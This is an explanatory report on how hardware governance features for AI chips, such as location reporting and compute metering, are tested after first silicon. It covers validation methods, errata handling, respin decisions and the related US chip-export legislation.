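# Testing and security review of AI chip governance features after first silicon

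## What must be tested before a governance feature on an AI chip can be trusted

A governance feature is a function on an AI chip that reports or restricts the chip's use so that others can check compliance with a rule. The rule might be an export licence that keeps the chip out of a particular country, or a treaty that limits how much computation a signatory uses to train AI models. The party whose chips are checked is the prover, and the party that checks them is the verifier. Today's rules mostly don't rely on such features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that AI regulations in the EU, the US and the UK all depend on computation figures that developers report themselves.

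*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that chips already sold by AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have much of the functionality that governance features require. It also warns that these functions need hardening before anyone relies on them against an opponent. Hardening them takes design work, and then a great deal of testing on real chips.

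### The main kinds of feature

Location reporting is the simplest kind of governance feature. A server sends the chip a message, times the reply and calculates the farthest away the chip could be.

Computation metering counts the arithmetic a chip performs, so that a verifier can tell whether a training run crossed a limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already contains counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power. But engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. Two other designs exist only as proposals. One spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip, using under 1% of an H100's transistors. The other puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors everything passing in and out. This second design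 is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would reduce speed.

An expiring licence works like a software subscription. The chip runs only while it holds a current licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, which the owner must keep renewing. Unlike a location report, a licence can stop a chip whose owner has broken no rule, an error called a false lockout.

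Signed workload records describe what a chip ran, such as how much computation or which dataset a training run used. The chip produces them inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment, so the verifier can check them without seeing the owner's data.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that those a treaty would need most, including metering and proof of training, are the least mature.

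### The parts they share

All of these features depend on a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks all other software before it runs. Its first instructions are stored in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Fuses next to this memory are one-time programmable bits that permanently store a key, a version number or a setting. When the chip powers on, it begins a process called secure boot. The root of trust checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip's own controllers), that piece checks the next one, and so on. Once the chip is running, it can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity, software or state.

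The important distinction for testing is whether a part of the chip can be changed after sale. A firmware mistake can be fixed with an update, but a mistake in read-only memory or in the wiring may require a respin (a new manufacturing run with a corrected design) and stays in every chip already sold.

### One location request from start to finish

The verifier's server generates a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock. The number must be unpredictable, or the owner could prepare a signed reply in advance. The message crosses the owner's network and host computer before it reaches the chip. Since the owner controls both, a sound design treats them as hostile and ensures that they can do nothing worse than delay or drop the message.

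Firmware passes the random number to the root of trust, which signs it together with a fingerprint of the running firmware, using a private key unique to that chip. The signed reply can be trusted only if secure boot admitted only genuine firmware and a version number held in fuses prevented a return to an older release with a known flaw. The key must come from a good source of randomness and must never leave the chip. An open debug port, which engineers need during development, could expose the key.

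When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature against a certificate that the manufacturer issued for that chip. The signature check depends on provisioning, the installation of keys, certificates and settings in each chip at the factory. If the factory mixed up its records or someone stole the manufacturer's signing key, a valid signature does not prove that the reply came from that chip. The server also compares the firmware fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

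Only then does the timing count. No signal outruns light, so the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × (T − t) / 2

where T is the measured round trip, t is the shortest time in which the chip can sign, and c is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Each millisecond therefore adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. The owner can slow a reply down, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The weak term is t. Suppose the verifier assumes that signing takes 7 milliseconds and some chips manage it in 5: those chips could be 300 kilometres beyond the calculated limit. Only measurements on manufactured chips can settle that number.

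Estimates of location accuracy differ. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill of that name, gives about 50 miles and mentions working prototypes on the H100. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites the engineer Tim Fist, who expected only country-level accuracy. By the formula above, a 50-mile margin allows roughly half a millisecond of unexplained delay in the network and the chip combined. That limit is hard to meet over the public internet, and meeting it would matter most for a data centre near a border.

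The measurement shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. If the owner extracts the key, a machine in a permitted country can send the replies while the chip runs elsewhere. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may be broken, disconnected or smuggled.

### The owner as opponent

A governance feature on an AI chip has to hold against the chip's owner, whereas most chip security protects the owner against outsiders. CNAS lists some everyday precedents: iPhones block unauthorised apps, and many multiplayer games use a security chip to stop players from cheating. Unlike most people who cheat at games, though, the owner of an AI chip may have the help of a state laboratory.

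The owner of an AI chip has physical possession of it for years and can buy spare chips to destroy while learning how they work, with no deadline and no risk of setting off an alarm. A chip sold today must therefore also withstand the laboratory equipment of several years from now. The owner controls the network connection and can decline security updates, unless the chip is designed not to run without them, as CNAS proposes. Commercial chips usually lack defences against a well-funded attacker with physical access.

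If every chip holds the same secret, an opponent who breaks one has broken them all. But if each chip has its own key, the opponent must repeat the work on each one, so the useful measure is the cost per chip of breaking thousands.

How strong a feature's security must be also depends on who owns the chip and what inspectors can see. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, while Ansari sorts opponents into commercial actors, non-state groups and states. They differ somewhat on the goal. Ansari argues for tamper evidence, so that interference leaves a mark inspectors can find, as in nuclear safeguards. CNAS regards tamper evidence as a useful intermediate step towards chips that resist tampering outright. The choice between these goals depends on whether inspectors can visit, because tamper evidence is useless if nobody checks for it.

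### Working, resisting attack, and convincing a rival

People who call a feature "proven" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Testers can measure whether a feature works, for example by sending a million location requests and counting the wrong replies. The H100's counters may well pass this kind of test, since they are meant to give engineers accurate numbers.

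Resistance to attack is harder to establish, because the only evidence for it is that attempts to break the feature have failed. If a red team (specialists who try to defeat the feature as a real opponent would) fails after three months, that shows only that this team couldn't defeat it with that budget in that time. Failed attacks are still the best evidence available, and they are stronger evidence when the testing lasts longer and the attackers are more varied.

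A rival needs evidence that does not rest on the manufacturer's word. A verifier wants to know that the chips in the field match the design that reviewers examined. The prover also worries that the feature might do more than its stated job. Nvidia made a version of this objection in 2025, insisting that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). A classified review by the manufacturer's own government would not reassure a foreign owner with this worry. Such an owner will want to read the design, choose sample chips at random and attack them in its own laboratory. The same access would also help it find flaws that it could keep secret and exploit later.

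### The stages from tape-out to reliance

Before manufacture, engineers check a chip's design by simulation, emulation and mathematical proof, which is called design verification. The stages that follow overlap in practice, but each can reveal something the earlier ones cannot.

1. Tape-out, the release of the finished design to the factory: the final checks cover the complete layout, and can expose errors that tests of separate blocks missed.
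2. First silicon, the first working samples: power-on shows whether real circuits, fuses and memory behave as the simulation assumed.
3. Post-silicon validation, the testing of real chips before the decision to mass-produce: weeks at full speed reach rare states that a slow simulation never gets to.
4. Corrections: each documented departure from the specification is an erratum, and a respin to remove one produces a new stepping, or numbered version, which shows whether the fix worked and what else it disturbed.
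5. Closing debug access: only a chip in its shipping state can show whether the doors that engineers used are really shut.
6. Provisioning: duplicate, missing or mismatched keys appear once the factory installs them in quantity.
7. Outside review and red-teaming: people who did not design the feature find the assumptions that its designers never questioned.
8. Pilot use in data centres: a fault that strikes one chip in ten thousand will probably not show up among fifty laboratory samples, but it will in a large fleet.
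9. Reliance: the rival's response shows whether the evidence persuades anyone outside the project, and the first serious flaw shows whether the manufacturer can repair chips in the field.

CNAS recommends carrying out the last stages gradually, with export licences that depend on a chip's security features and use in harder settings allowed as more testing is done. By published estimates, the whole effort would take years.

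### Why a feature may be hurried

The clearest pressure at present comes from the US Congress, where the Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text of March 2026, which allows one year from enactment and calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. A version offered in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill keeps the one-year limit (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Under that version, a report to Congress is due at 210 days and draft rules at 270, which could leave 95 days between the draft and the final rule.

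One year is too short to develop a new chip, and the amendment seems to have been written with that in mind. On-site audits and written confirmations from trusted companies would also count as mechanisms, and the amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check that needs hardware changes. (This is weaker than the outright ban on kill switches that the Center for AI Safety describes.) Any on-chip feature that met the deadline would most likely be firmware on existing designs, with whatever root of trust and debug locks those designs already have. An estimate of what large-scale circumvention would cost is not due until the two-year mark, when the requirement would already be in effect.

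The public argument over chip tracking has been about feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's private reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". It also reports that Foster said the company never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster's account, if accurate, is evidence that Nvidia can make the feature work. The "untested" objection is still fair, because the account doesn't show whether anyone has tested the feature against an owner who wants to defeat it.

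It is not yet clear whether the one-year limit will become law. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act had been one of three under consideration. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) describes two of its provisions, a cap on chip shipments to China and a bar on licences for the most advanced chips, but does not mention the Chip Security Act. Because the news item is short, the omission does not show whether the Act was included, so anyone planning around the deadline should check the bill itself. Foster intends to introduce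 a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate.

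## Powering on the first chips and testing the feature's functions

A governance feature that needs new hardware gets its first real test when packaged chips arrive from the factory. In the work that follows, called bring-up, engineers get the chip to switch on, restore its functions a few at a time, and then try to make it fail. In *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era*, Mishra, Morad and colleagues (2017) describe how chip companies do this and say that they restore the security functions late.

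### From first power to a working chip

Engineers first look for a power-on recipe, a combination of settings with which the chip starts reliably. If the chip doesn't start, its built-in debugging circuits usually don't work either, so the engineers can see almost nothing and have to guess. They mount the chip on a special board that lets them control many of its settings, and they switch off everything complicated, including power management, the security functions and the normal firmware boot. Finding a stable recipe takes a few days to a week. Turning the disabled functions back on, one by one, can take several more weeks.

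This order makes sense for the chip as a whole, but it delays testing of a governance feature. Secure boot and attestation are among the functions that engineers remove first, and a location report or a meter means little without them. So for perhaps the first month, the feature either doesn't run or runs without a working root of trust. Companies often fix a product's launch date years ahead, and unless they move it, a late start leaves less time to test the feature.

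Running an AI model mainly exercises a chip's arithmetic units, memory and software, and a chip can do that with its security functions switched off. A very fast bring-up therefore does not by itself show that the security functions work. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026), which announced an AI chip of that name, says that AI models were running within days of the first packaged part's arrival, and that the chip reached its first data-centre rack in less than half the time of comparable programmes. Microsoft credits extensive modelling before manufacture.

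Once the chip starts reliably, four overlapping kinds of testing begin. Logic validation checks that the circuits do what the design intended, using tests that experts write for particular functions and very large numbers of random tests. At this stage, engineers find out whether a meter counts correctly. Compatibility validation tests the chip with other products, commonly more than a dozen operating systems, a hundred peripherals and 500 applications. Electrical validation varies voltage and other operating conditions on a sample of chips, since manufacturing leaves slight differences between them. Speed testing looks for the slowest path through the circuits, which limits how fast the clock can run. This matters for location reporting because the clock affects how quickly a chip can sign a reply.

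### Why real chips reveal bugs that simulation misses

Mishra and colleagues estimate that a detailed simulation runs about a billion times slower than the chip, so one minute of chip operation would take about 1,900 years to simulate. Elsewhere they say that one second of operation takes days or weeks to simulate, which would put a minute at a few months to a few years. The estimates may differ because simulation speed depends heavily on how much of the chip the model includes, but at either speed nobody can simulate a day of normal use.

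Emulators, which imitate the design in hardware, are faster than software simulation. The one IBM used for its POWER8 server processor was still over a million times slower than the real chip, so emulating one minute of the chip's operation would have taken about two years. If a location reply needs 7 milliseconds of signing on the real chip, simulating one reply takes 81 days at a billion times slower. At a million times slower, it takes about two hours, during which a real chip can sign a million replies. A fault that affects one reply in 100,000 is therefore practically impossible to find before manufacture, but testing on a real chip can reveal it within minutes.

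Some faults don't appear in a simulation of the logic. *E-QED* (Singh, Barrett and Mitra, 2017) distinguishes logic bugs, which are mistakes in the design, from electrical bugs, which come from interference between wires, power supply noise, heat or manufacturing variations. Conventional checks before manufacture generally can't find electrical bugs.

A real chip runs faster than a simulation, but engineers can see less of what happens inside it. A simulator can show any signal in the design at any moment, whereas a real chip shows about a hundred. The chip records them in a small memory called a trace buffer, which might hold 128 signals for 2,048 clock cycles, or about two millionths of a second at a clock rate of one gigahertz.

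Designers also have to choose the visible signals before tape-out, when they don't yet know what will go wrong. They usually discover that an important signal is missing when they can't explain a failure, and adding it then takes a respin. Whoever is responsible for a governance feature therefore needs to ask early for visible signals from the meter and the signing path. Security engineers may object, since the same wiring can expose keys.

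### From a failed test to a known cause

Suppose that during an overnight run a few location replies come back with invalid signatures. The engineers first check the obvious causes, such as the power supply, the switches on the board and the certificate on the test server. If none of these explains the failure, it becomes a "pre-sighting".

The team then tries to reproduce the failure by repeating the run at different temperatures and voltages, and with different firmware and workloads. It might find that the bad signatures appear in about one run in three, always when the chip wakes from a power-saving state under heavy load. That is repeatable enough, because runs on real chips are quick. The failure is now called a "sighting" and gets its own debug team.

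Deciding what to do with a sighting is called disposition. The team brings in the chip's architects and designers and specialists in the functions involved (here, power management and secure boot). They agree on how to track the failure and work around it, and from then on they call it a bug.

To fix the bug, the team has to find its cause, which may lie in a completely different part of the chip from the one where the failure appears. For instance, the signing circuit might be fine while the memory controller sends it corrupted input. Engineers usually build a much shorter scenario that produces the same failure and replay it in simulation, where every signal is visible. "There is an element of luck in there," says Colin McKellar of the chip designer Imagination Technologies in Semiconductor Engineering's *Transforming Silicon Bring-Up*. The team also has to recognise when several failures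 share one cause, and check that the fix doesn't introduce a new error.

Fixing a hardware bug requires a new stepping, and no company can afford one for every bug, so the team can't fix each bug before looking for the next, as a programmer usually can. It must work around each bug before testing can continue, often before it knows the cause. The workaround has to remove the bug's effects without hiding other bugs.

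The easy workaround for the bad signatures is to stop the chip from entering the power-saving state. Everyone else can then continue working, but nobody is testing the governance feature in that state, so a second bug there would stay hidden until the workaround was removed. The test record should list which tests each workaround has suspended. An immediate redesign may not solve the problem either, because, as *Chat Debugging* (2026) points out, revising a chip before the causes are clear can lead to another revision.

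### How long the bugs took on IBM's POWER8

Some of the best public figures on how long this takes come from IBM's POWER8, a chip with 12 processor cores and more than 5 billion transistors. IBM's laboratory team began preparing its tests as soon as the chip's main features were settled, long before any samples existed.

About 1% of all POWER8 bugs turned up after manufacture. IBM found half of these in the first three months, even though the team spent much of the first two on unstable hardware and on sorting good chips from bad ones. Mishra and colleagues give the time from the first appearance of a bug to the discovery of its cause:

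| Severity of bug | Average days to find the cause | Days within which 90% were explained |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6.0 | 12 |
| Medium | 10.1 | 20 |
| Low | 9.9 | 22 |

They attributed the shorter times for severe bugs to experienced staff, who guessed early which failures mattered most. A laboratory that ranks bugs by their effect on customers might well give those in a governance feature the lowest priority. For example, a meter that occasionally undercounts doesn't crash anything or slow the chip down.

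IBM debugged its next chip, the POWER9, faster. *Post-Silicon Validation of the IBM POWER9 Processor* (Kolan, Mendelson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team handled 30% more logic bugs than on the POWER8 in 80% of the time. According to a review of the paper on the industry site SemiWiki, the time needed to explain 90% of the bugs fell from 31 days to 17. The 31 days don't match the POWER8 figures above, where no class of bug took more than 22 days. One possible reason is that the POWER9 team considered a cause established only after reproducing the bug in simulation, on the emulator and in the laboratory.

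More staff and sample chips let a company work on many bugs at once, but they help less with a single difficult bug. If such a bug appears a week before the decision to mass-produce and takes three weeks to diagnose, the company has to delay the product, switch off the function or ship without knowing the cause.

### Shortening the search with Quick Error Detection

Much of the time spent finding a bug is due to the delay between an error and its first visible effect. *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (Singh, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a bug based on one from a commercial chip. Two writes to neighbouring parts of a cache (fast memory next to a processor core), within two clock cycles of each other, delayed the cache's next message by five cycles, so the core read an out-of-date value. The core used that value millions of cycles later, and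 the system froze. By then, a trace buffer holding about a thousand cycles of activity contained nothing useful.

Quick Error Detection, or QED, changes the test program so that errors show up soon after they happen. The changed program performs each operation twice, using separate registers and areas of memory, and checks every few instructions that the two results match.

In *Quick Error Detection Tests with Fast Runtimes for Effective Post-Silicon Validation*, Lin, Eswaran and colleagues (2015) measured the benefit of Quick Error Detection (QED) on a simulated eight-core processor, using bugs modelled on difficult ones from commercial chips. With ordinary tests, an error could stay hidden for hundreds of millions of cycles. With a hardware-assisted version of QED, every detected error appeared within 7,000 cycles and most within a few hundred, and the tests caught up to twice as many bugs.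 These tests took five to six times as long to run as ordinary ones, and the added checking circuits increased the chip's area by 0.4%. Without those circuits, the slowest QED tests took more than 50,000 times as long as ordinary tests.

Later versions also automate the search for the cause. Symbolic QED traced the freezing bug to the right cache in two and a half hours, a search that could take engineers days or months by hand. *E-QED* does something similar for electrical bugs and took nine hours on average. These results come from OpenSPARC T2, an open-source design with 500 million transistors. Maia 200, an AI chip, has more than 140 billion, so these times may not hold for AI chips. AI tools may help too, but *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) found little research on using them at this stage.

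Testers can apply the idea behind QED to a governance feature with fairly little effort. They can compare a meter with an independent count after every small piece of work, so they know within moments which piece went wrong. With only one comparison at the end of a day-long run, they would learn almost nothing about the cause of a 0.1% shortfall.

### A test list for metering and location reporting

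Ordinary use will test a governance feature in its normal state, but problems are more likely when the chip changes from one state to another. An owner can trigger most of these changes at will. The list below follows from how the two features work.

| Condition to create | What must hold for a meter | What must hold for a location reply |
|---|---|---|
| Resets at random moments, including while the chip saves its total or signs a reply | The saved total never falls, and the chip loses no more of the count than its specification allows | The chip sends a correct reply or none, and never answers with an old random number |
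| Entering and leaving every power-saving state under load | The total matches an independent count after each wake | The first reply after waking has a valid signature |
| Clock and voltage changes across the whole permitted range, including mid-task | The same work gives the same count at every speed | Signing never takes less time than the verifier assumes |
| Several virtual machines (software-made computers) sharing one chip, with pausing, copying and restoring | Their counts add up to the chip's total, and restoring an old copy doesn't lower it | Every reply carries the identity of the physical chip |
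| Firmware updates, interrupted updates and attempts to return to an old version | The total survives, and the chip refuses a version with a known flaw | The reply names the firmware that is actually running, and testers measure the signing time again |
| Counter overflow | The total continues correctly past the counter's limit | Any counter that numbers the requests never starts again from zero |

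Real bug reports give particular reason to run the power-saving tests. Lin and colleagues worked with validation teams on difficult bugs from commercial server and mobile chips, some of which took several weeks each to debug. The errors occurred as the chip left a power-saving state. The next value that a processor core read from memory might come back as zero, arrive late or not arrive at all. If that value were a meter's running total, the chip could lose its record of past use, and an owner who noticed could put the chip to sleep to erase it.

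A faster clock shortens the signing time. If the verifier assumes 7 milliseconds, which is correct at the normal clock speed, an owner who runs the signing circuit 10% faster cuts the time to about 6.4 milliseconds, so the chip could be about 95 kilometres beyond the calculated limit. Testers therefore need to know the signing time at the fastest clock speed at which the chip works, which may be higher than the speed on the data sheet.

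Maia 200 can perform more than 10 million billion low-precision operations a second, so a 64-bit counter that recorded every operation would overflow in about half an hour. A designer can avoid this by counting in larger units or by adding a second counter, but with a second counter, testers also need to check the handover from the first. They can save time by setting the first counter just below its limit and letting it overflow. Shipped chips must not let anyone set the counter, since an owner could use this to lower the recorded count.

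After testing each condition alone, engineers should combine them at random, for example by triggering a reset during a firmware update while two virtual machines are running. The case study *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) found that tests with known correct answers missed bugs that only random inputs exposed.

### What should count as a pass

The result has to come from the configuration that will ship, which is the final firmware on the final stepping, with the security functions on, debug access closed, and only the workarounds that customers will also receive. A meter that counted perfectly in the second week with secure boot switched off has passed a useful early check, but that doesn't show it will work in the shipping configuration.

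Testers also need to check the meter against an independently calculated operation count. Multiplying two square matrices of size n by the standard method takes about 2n³ operations, so for n = 8,192 the meter should read close to 1.1 trillion. The specification must set the acceptable error in advance and define a combined multiply-and-add as either one operation or two. Otherwise testers can explain away almost any discrepancy.

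The number of trials limits how low a failure rate testers can claim. If a test runs n times without a failure, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. A million correct location replies therefore put the failure rate below about three in a million, which could still mean seven bad replies a day in a fleet of 100,000 chips that each answer once an hour. The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the whole fleet, so they should cover many chips and the full range of temperatures and voltages, not just one chip on a bench at room temperature.

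Manufacturing defects in individual chips are harder to rule out this way. Mishra and colleagues say that companies typically want fewer than 50 defects per million before mass production. Showing directly that a governance feature meets that target would take about 60,000 chips without a failure, far more than a laboratory has at this stage. Early samples can establish that the design works, but each later chip still needs to be checked at the factory. Even those checks won't catch everything. According to the NSF workshop report, significant numbers of defective chips already get past manufacturing tests.

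Testers should also show that their tests reached the difficult states, for example by reporting how many times the chip woke from sleep with a request pending. IBM measured whether its POWER8 tests reached such states by running them on an emulator, with monitoring circuits that would have taken up too much space and power in the real chip. It used the results to choose which tests to run in the laboratory.

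Finally, the feature should have no unexplained sightings left. If it has even once put a valid signature on a wrong reply, nobody can rule out that an owner could cause this on demand until someone finds the reason. A company can reasonably ship a chip with a rare, unexplained slowdown, by contrast.

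## Handling errata and deciding whether to remake the chip

By the time a company decides whether to mass-produce a chip, its engineers usually know of more bugs than it can afford to fix in the hardware. A respin removes some, workarounds hide others, and the rest ship with the chip as errata. Intel's *Specification Update*, which lists a processor's errata, requires designers to assume that every erratum listed for a stepping is present in every chip of that stepping, and a verifier should make the same assumption.

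The list of errata keeps growing after a chip goes on sale. Intel first published its *Specification Update* (2026) for Wildcat Lake processors in April 2026 and added erratum 34 the following month. So a verifier who approves a stepping is also accepting some bugs that nobody has found yet.

### What published errata have in common

*RemembERR* (Solt, Jattke and Razavi, 2022) collected the errata that Intel and AMD had published for their main processor families between 2008 and 2022. The lists held 2,563 entries, but many described the same bug in different generations of chip. Merging the duplicates left 1,128 distinct errata, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Two researchers then independently labelled each erratum by its triggers, the operating mode in which it appears and its effects.

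According to *RemembERR*, 49% of the errata need at least two kinds of trigger together, so tests that change one condition at a time miss almost half of the documented bugs. The most common triggers are writes to configuration registers (small memories that hold the chip's settings), changes of power state, and throttling, in which the chip slows down to save power. More than two-thirds of the errata occur inside a virtual machine or require a special mode reserved for firmware. Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9% of its errata and AMD suggested none for 28.1% of its own, or about a third overall.

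These percentages are for general-purpose processors and may differ for AI chips. But a governance feature depends heavily on the functions that are the most common triggers. A meter or a licence check will probably keep its limits and on-off setting in configuration registers, and it has to save its running total whenever the chip powers down. The owner decides when the chip powers down, and may be able to write to some of the registers.

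One combination worth testing early is a change of setting inside a virtual machine just before the chip goes to sleep, while the chip is throttling. Ten conditions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, few enough to run each thousands of times on real chips. Before tape-out, designers can also reduce the risk of such bugs by giving the feature its own power supply, so that the rest of the chip can sleep without disturbing it. They can also store settings in fuses, which a stray register write can't overwrite, although the manufacturer then can't change them freely when the rule changes.

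### When a harmless bug is fatal to a governance feature

Besides ranking bugs by their effect on customers, a company whose chip has a governance feature needs to ask whether the chip's owner could gain by triggering each bug on purpose. A bug that needs three unusual conditions might never occur by accident, but an owner can create all three, and the published erratum may describe them.

An older Intel *Specification Update*, a list of errata, describes a processor whose counters for time spent in sleep states become inaccurate if it sleeps for more than 40 seconds without waking. The only consequence Intel gives is that monitoring programs will report the wrong times. That is trivial for most customers, but a verifier who used similar counters to confirm that an AI chip had been idle could get a false answer. Testers could also easily miss the bug, because a test that put the chip to sleep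 for ten seconds at a time would never trigger it.

Another erratum in the same *Specification Update* affects a register that controls some of the processor's features. After a cold start, the register and the bit that locks it may contain random values. Intel warns that the computer may fail to start up. If a register with this bug held a governance feature's on-off setting, the computer might instead start normally with the feature off or the lock open, which would be worse. The owner could restart the chip any number of times to try to get this result.

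Some bugs harm the product more than they weaken enforcement of the rule. A rare hang, such as the one that can stop certain AMD server processors after about 1,044 days without a restart, delays the owner's work but doesn't help the owner cheat.

The existing "security-critical" label doesn't separate these cases. *SPECS* (2015), a study of seven years of errata from commercial processors, classed 28 of 301 as security-critical. A miscounted sleep time would not normally qualify, because it exposes no one's data. The company therefore has to review its whole errata list again, treating the chip's owner as the attacker.

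Some bugs should block reliance on the feature however rarely they occur: a meter that reads low, a valid signature on a false statement, a lock that sometimes opens, and a signing time shorter than the verifier assumes. A meter that reads high is also a serious fault, because it could lead to a false lockout, but its owner will complain about it. Manufacturers learn about many bugs from customers, but they may never hear about bugs like a meter that reads low, because the owner has every reason to keep quiet.

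### Patching, switching off or remaking

Once the company has decided that a bug matters, it has four main choices.

| Choice | What it can repair | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware or microcode patch | Firmware mistakes, and hardware faults that firmware can steer around | Days to weeks, plus retesting | Staff time |
| Switching a function off | Faults in any function that has an off switch | Days, plus retesting | Loss of the function |
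| Metal-layer respin | Faults that new wiring can correct | Part of the time for a full respin | Part of a set of masks, plus new wafers |
| Full respin | Almost any design fault | Up to two months to remake the chip, and perhaps four to six months including diagnosis and retesting | $5–7 million upwards, and tens of millions for the most advanced chips |

The times for patching and switching off are rough estimates, based on neither needing the factory. The two-month figure and the lower cost come from *Chat Debugging*, a study of how students repair circuits, which gives them as general background and not for AI chips specifically. Masks are the patterned plates a factory uses to print each layer of a chip. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says that a full set costs tens of millions of dollars at 3 nanometres, one of the most advanced manufacturing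 processes, and that a company can lose an entire product cycle to a single respin.

#### Patches

*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) explains how patches work on the processors in PCs and most servers. These processors carry out many of their instructions as smaller internal steps, called microcode. A patch intercepts a faulty instruction and substitutes new steps from a memory on the chip, whose small size limits how much a patch can hold. The memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the motherboard's firmware or the operating system has to reload the patch every time the computer starts.

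Some bugs can't be patched. Gabriele Svelto, a software engineer, explains that microcode can rarely fix logic on a critical path (the slowest route through the circuits), and that some patches work only if they load when the processor is first being set up.

The owner's computer has to load any patch to a governance feature, and an owner who benefits from the bug would prefer to keep the old firmware. The verifier can respond by removing the old version from its list of approved firmware, so that an unpatched chip fails the attestation check. This works well for a bug in the meter's firmware, for example, but it fails if the bug is in the root of trust or the signing path, because the chip might then sign a false statement about which version it is running.

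#### Switching a function off

Chip designers prepare for the decision about whether to remake a chip. Svelto says they commonly build new circuits so that microcode can disable them later, particularly ambitious circuits meant to raise performance.

Intel did this with its Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), which let several parts of a program work on shared data with less waiting. It began selling processors with TSX in mid-2013. In August 2014 it acknowledged that TSX could make a system behave unpredictably under a complex set of timing conditions, and it issued a microcode update that switched TSX off in the affected chips. Later steppings restored it. Intel's testing had missed the bug, and the processors had been on sale for more than a year before Intel acknowledged it. Customers lost a function they had paid for, but few programs used it yet, and the processors were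 otherwise as useful as before.

If a company did the same with a governance feature, every affected chip would keep running without the check. Owners would lose nothing, but the verifier could no longer monitor the chips already sold. The company would do better to switch off whatever triggers the bug. For example, if a meter loses its total in one power-saving state, the company can permanently disable that state and accept a higher electricity bill. The owner must not be able to turn the state back on, so the setting belongs in a fuse or in firmware that the root of trust checks.

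#### Respins

A factory builds a chip's transistors first, then adds many layers of metal wiring above them. A metal-layer respin keeps the transistors as they are and changes only some of the wiring. Designers usually scatter spare transistors around the chip so that new wiring can connect them to make a small correction. The contents of read-only memory are often set in the wiring too, so a metal-layer respin may be enough to fix a mistake in the boot code. If the factory has held back some wafers with only the transistors finished, it can add the new wiring to those and save several weeks.

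A full respin replaces all the masks and can correct much larger mistakes, such as a missing counter or a root of trust with too little memory. In either case, chips of the old stepping stay in use. A chip's attestation should therefore include its stepping so that the verifier can treat the versions differently.

Nvidia had to make a correction of this kind to Blackwell, an AI chip it announced in March 2024, even though it was one of the richest companies in the world and had customers waiting for the chip. In August 2024 it told investors that it had changed a mask to improve the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chip's functions had not needed to change, and he later described the flaw as entirely Nvidia's fault. Press reports had predicted a delay of three months or more, but Nvidia began volume shipments in the quarter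 that ended in January 2025.

### How often the first version is good enough to sell

Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, surveys chip projects every two years with the Wilson Research Group. A project has "first-silicon success" if its first version can go into production without a respin. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Verification Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* reported that 32% of projects achieved this in 2020. Siemens' *Part 12* (2022), which covers part of the next survey's results, reported 24%, then the lowest figure in twenty years, and its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) reported 14%. In 2026 the share was 5%, according to Siemens.

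Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that 320 of the 604 participants in the latest survey worked on the kind of chip discussed here. The rest worked on reprogrammable chips, whose logic can be changed without a respin. Five per cent of 320 is only 16 people, so the result is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Processor and AI chip projects were strongly represented, which makes the figure more relevant to governance features.

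The fall from 24% to 14% is harder to interpret because Siemens changed how it found participants. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that Siemens recruited participants from industry lists until 2022, and that from 2024 it used a company that supplies survey participants and screened them for relevant experience. The 2024 report, however, describes the old method. The wording of the recurring questions stayed the same, but the people answering them may have been different, so Siemens advises caution in comparing exact values across the change. The drop from 14% to 5% falls within the new period and is better evidence of a real decline, although participants skipped some of the 2024 questions unusually often.

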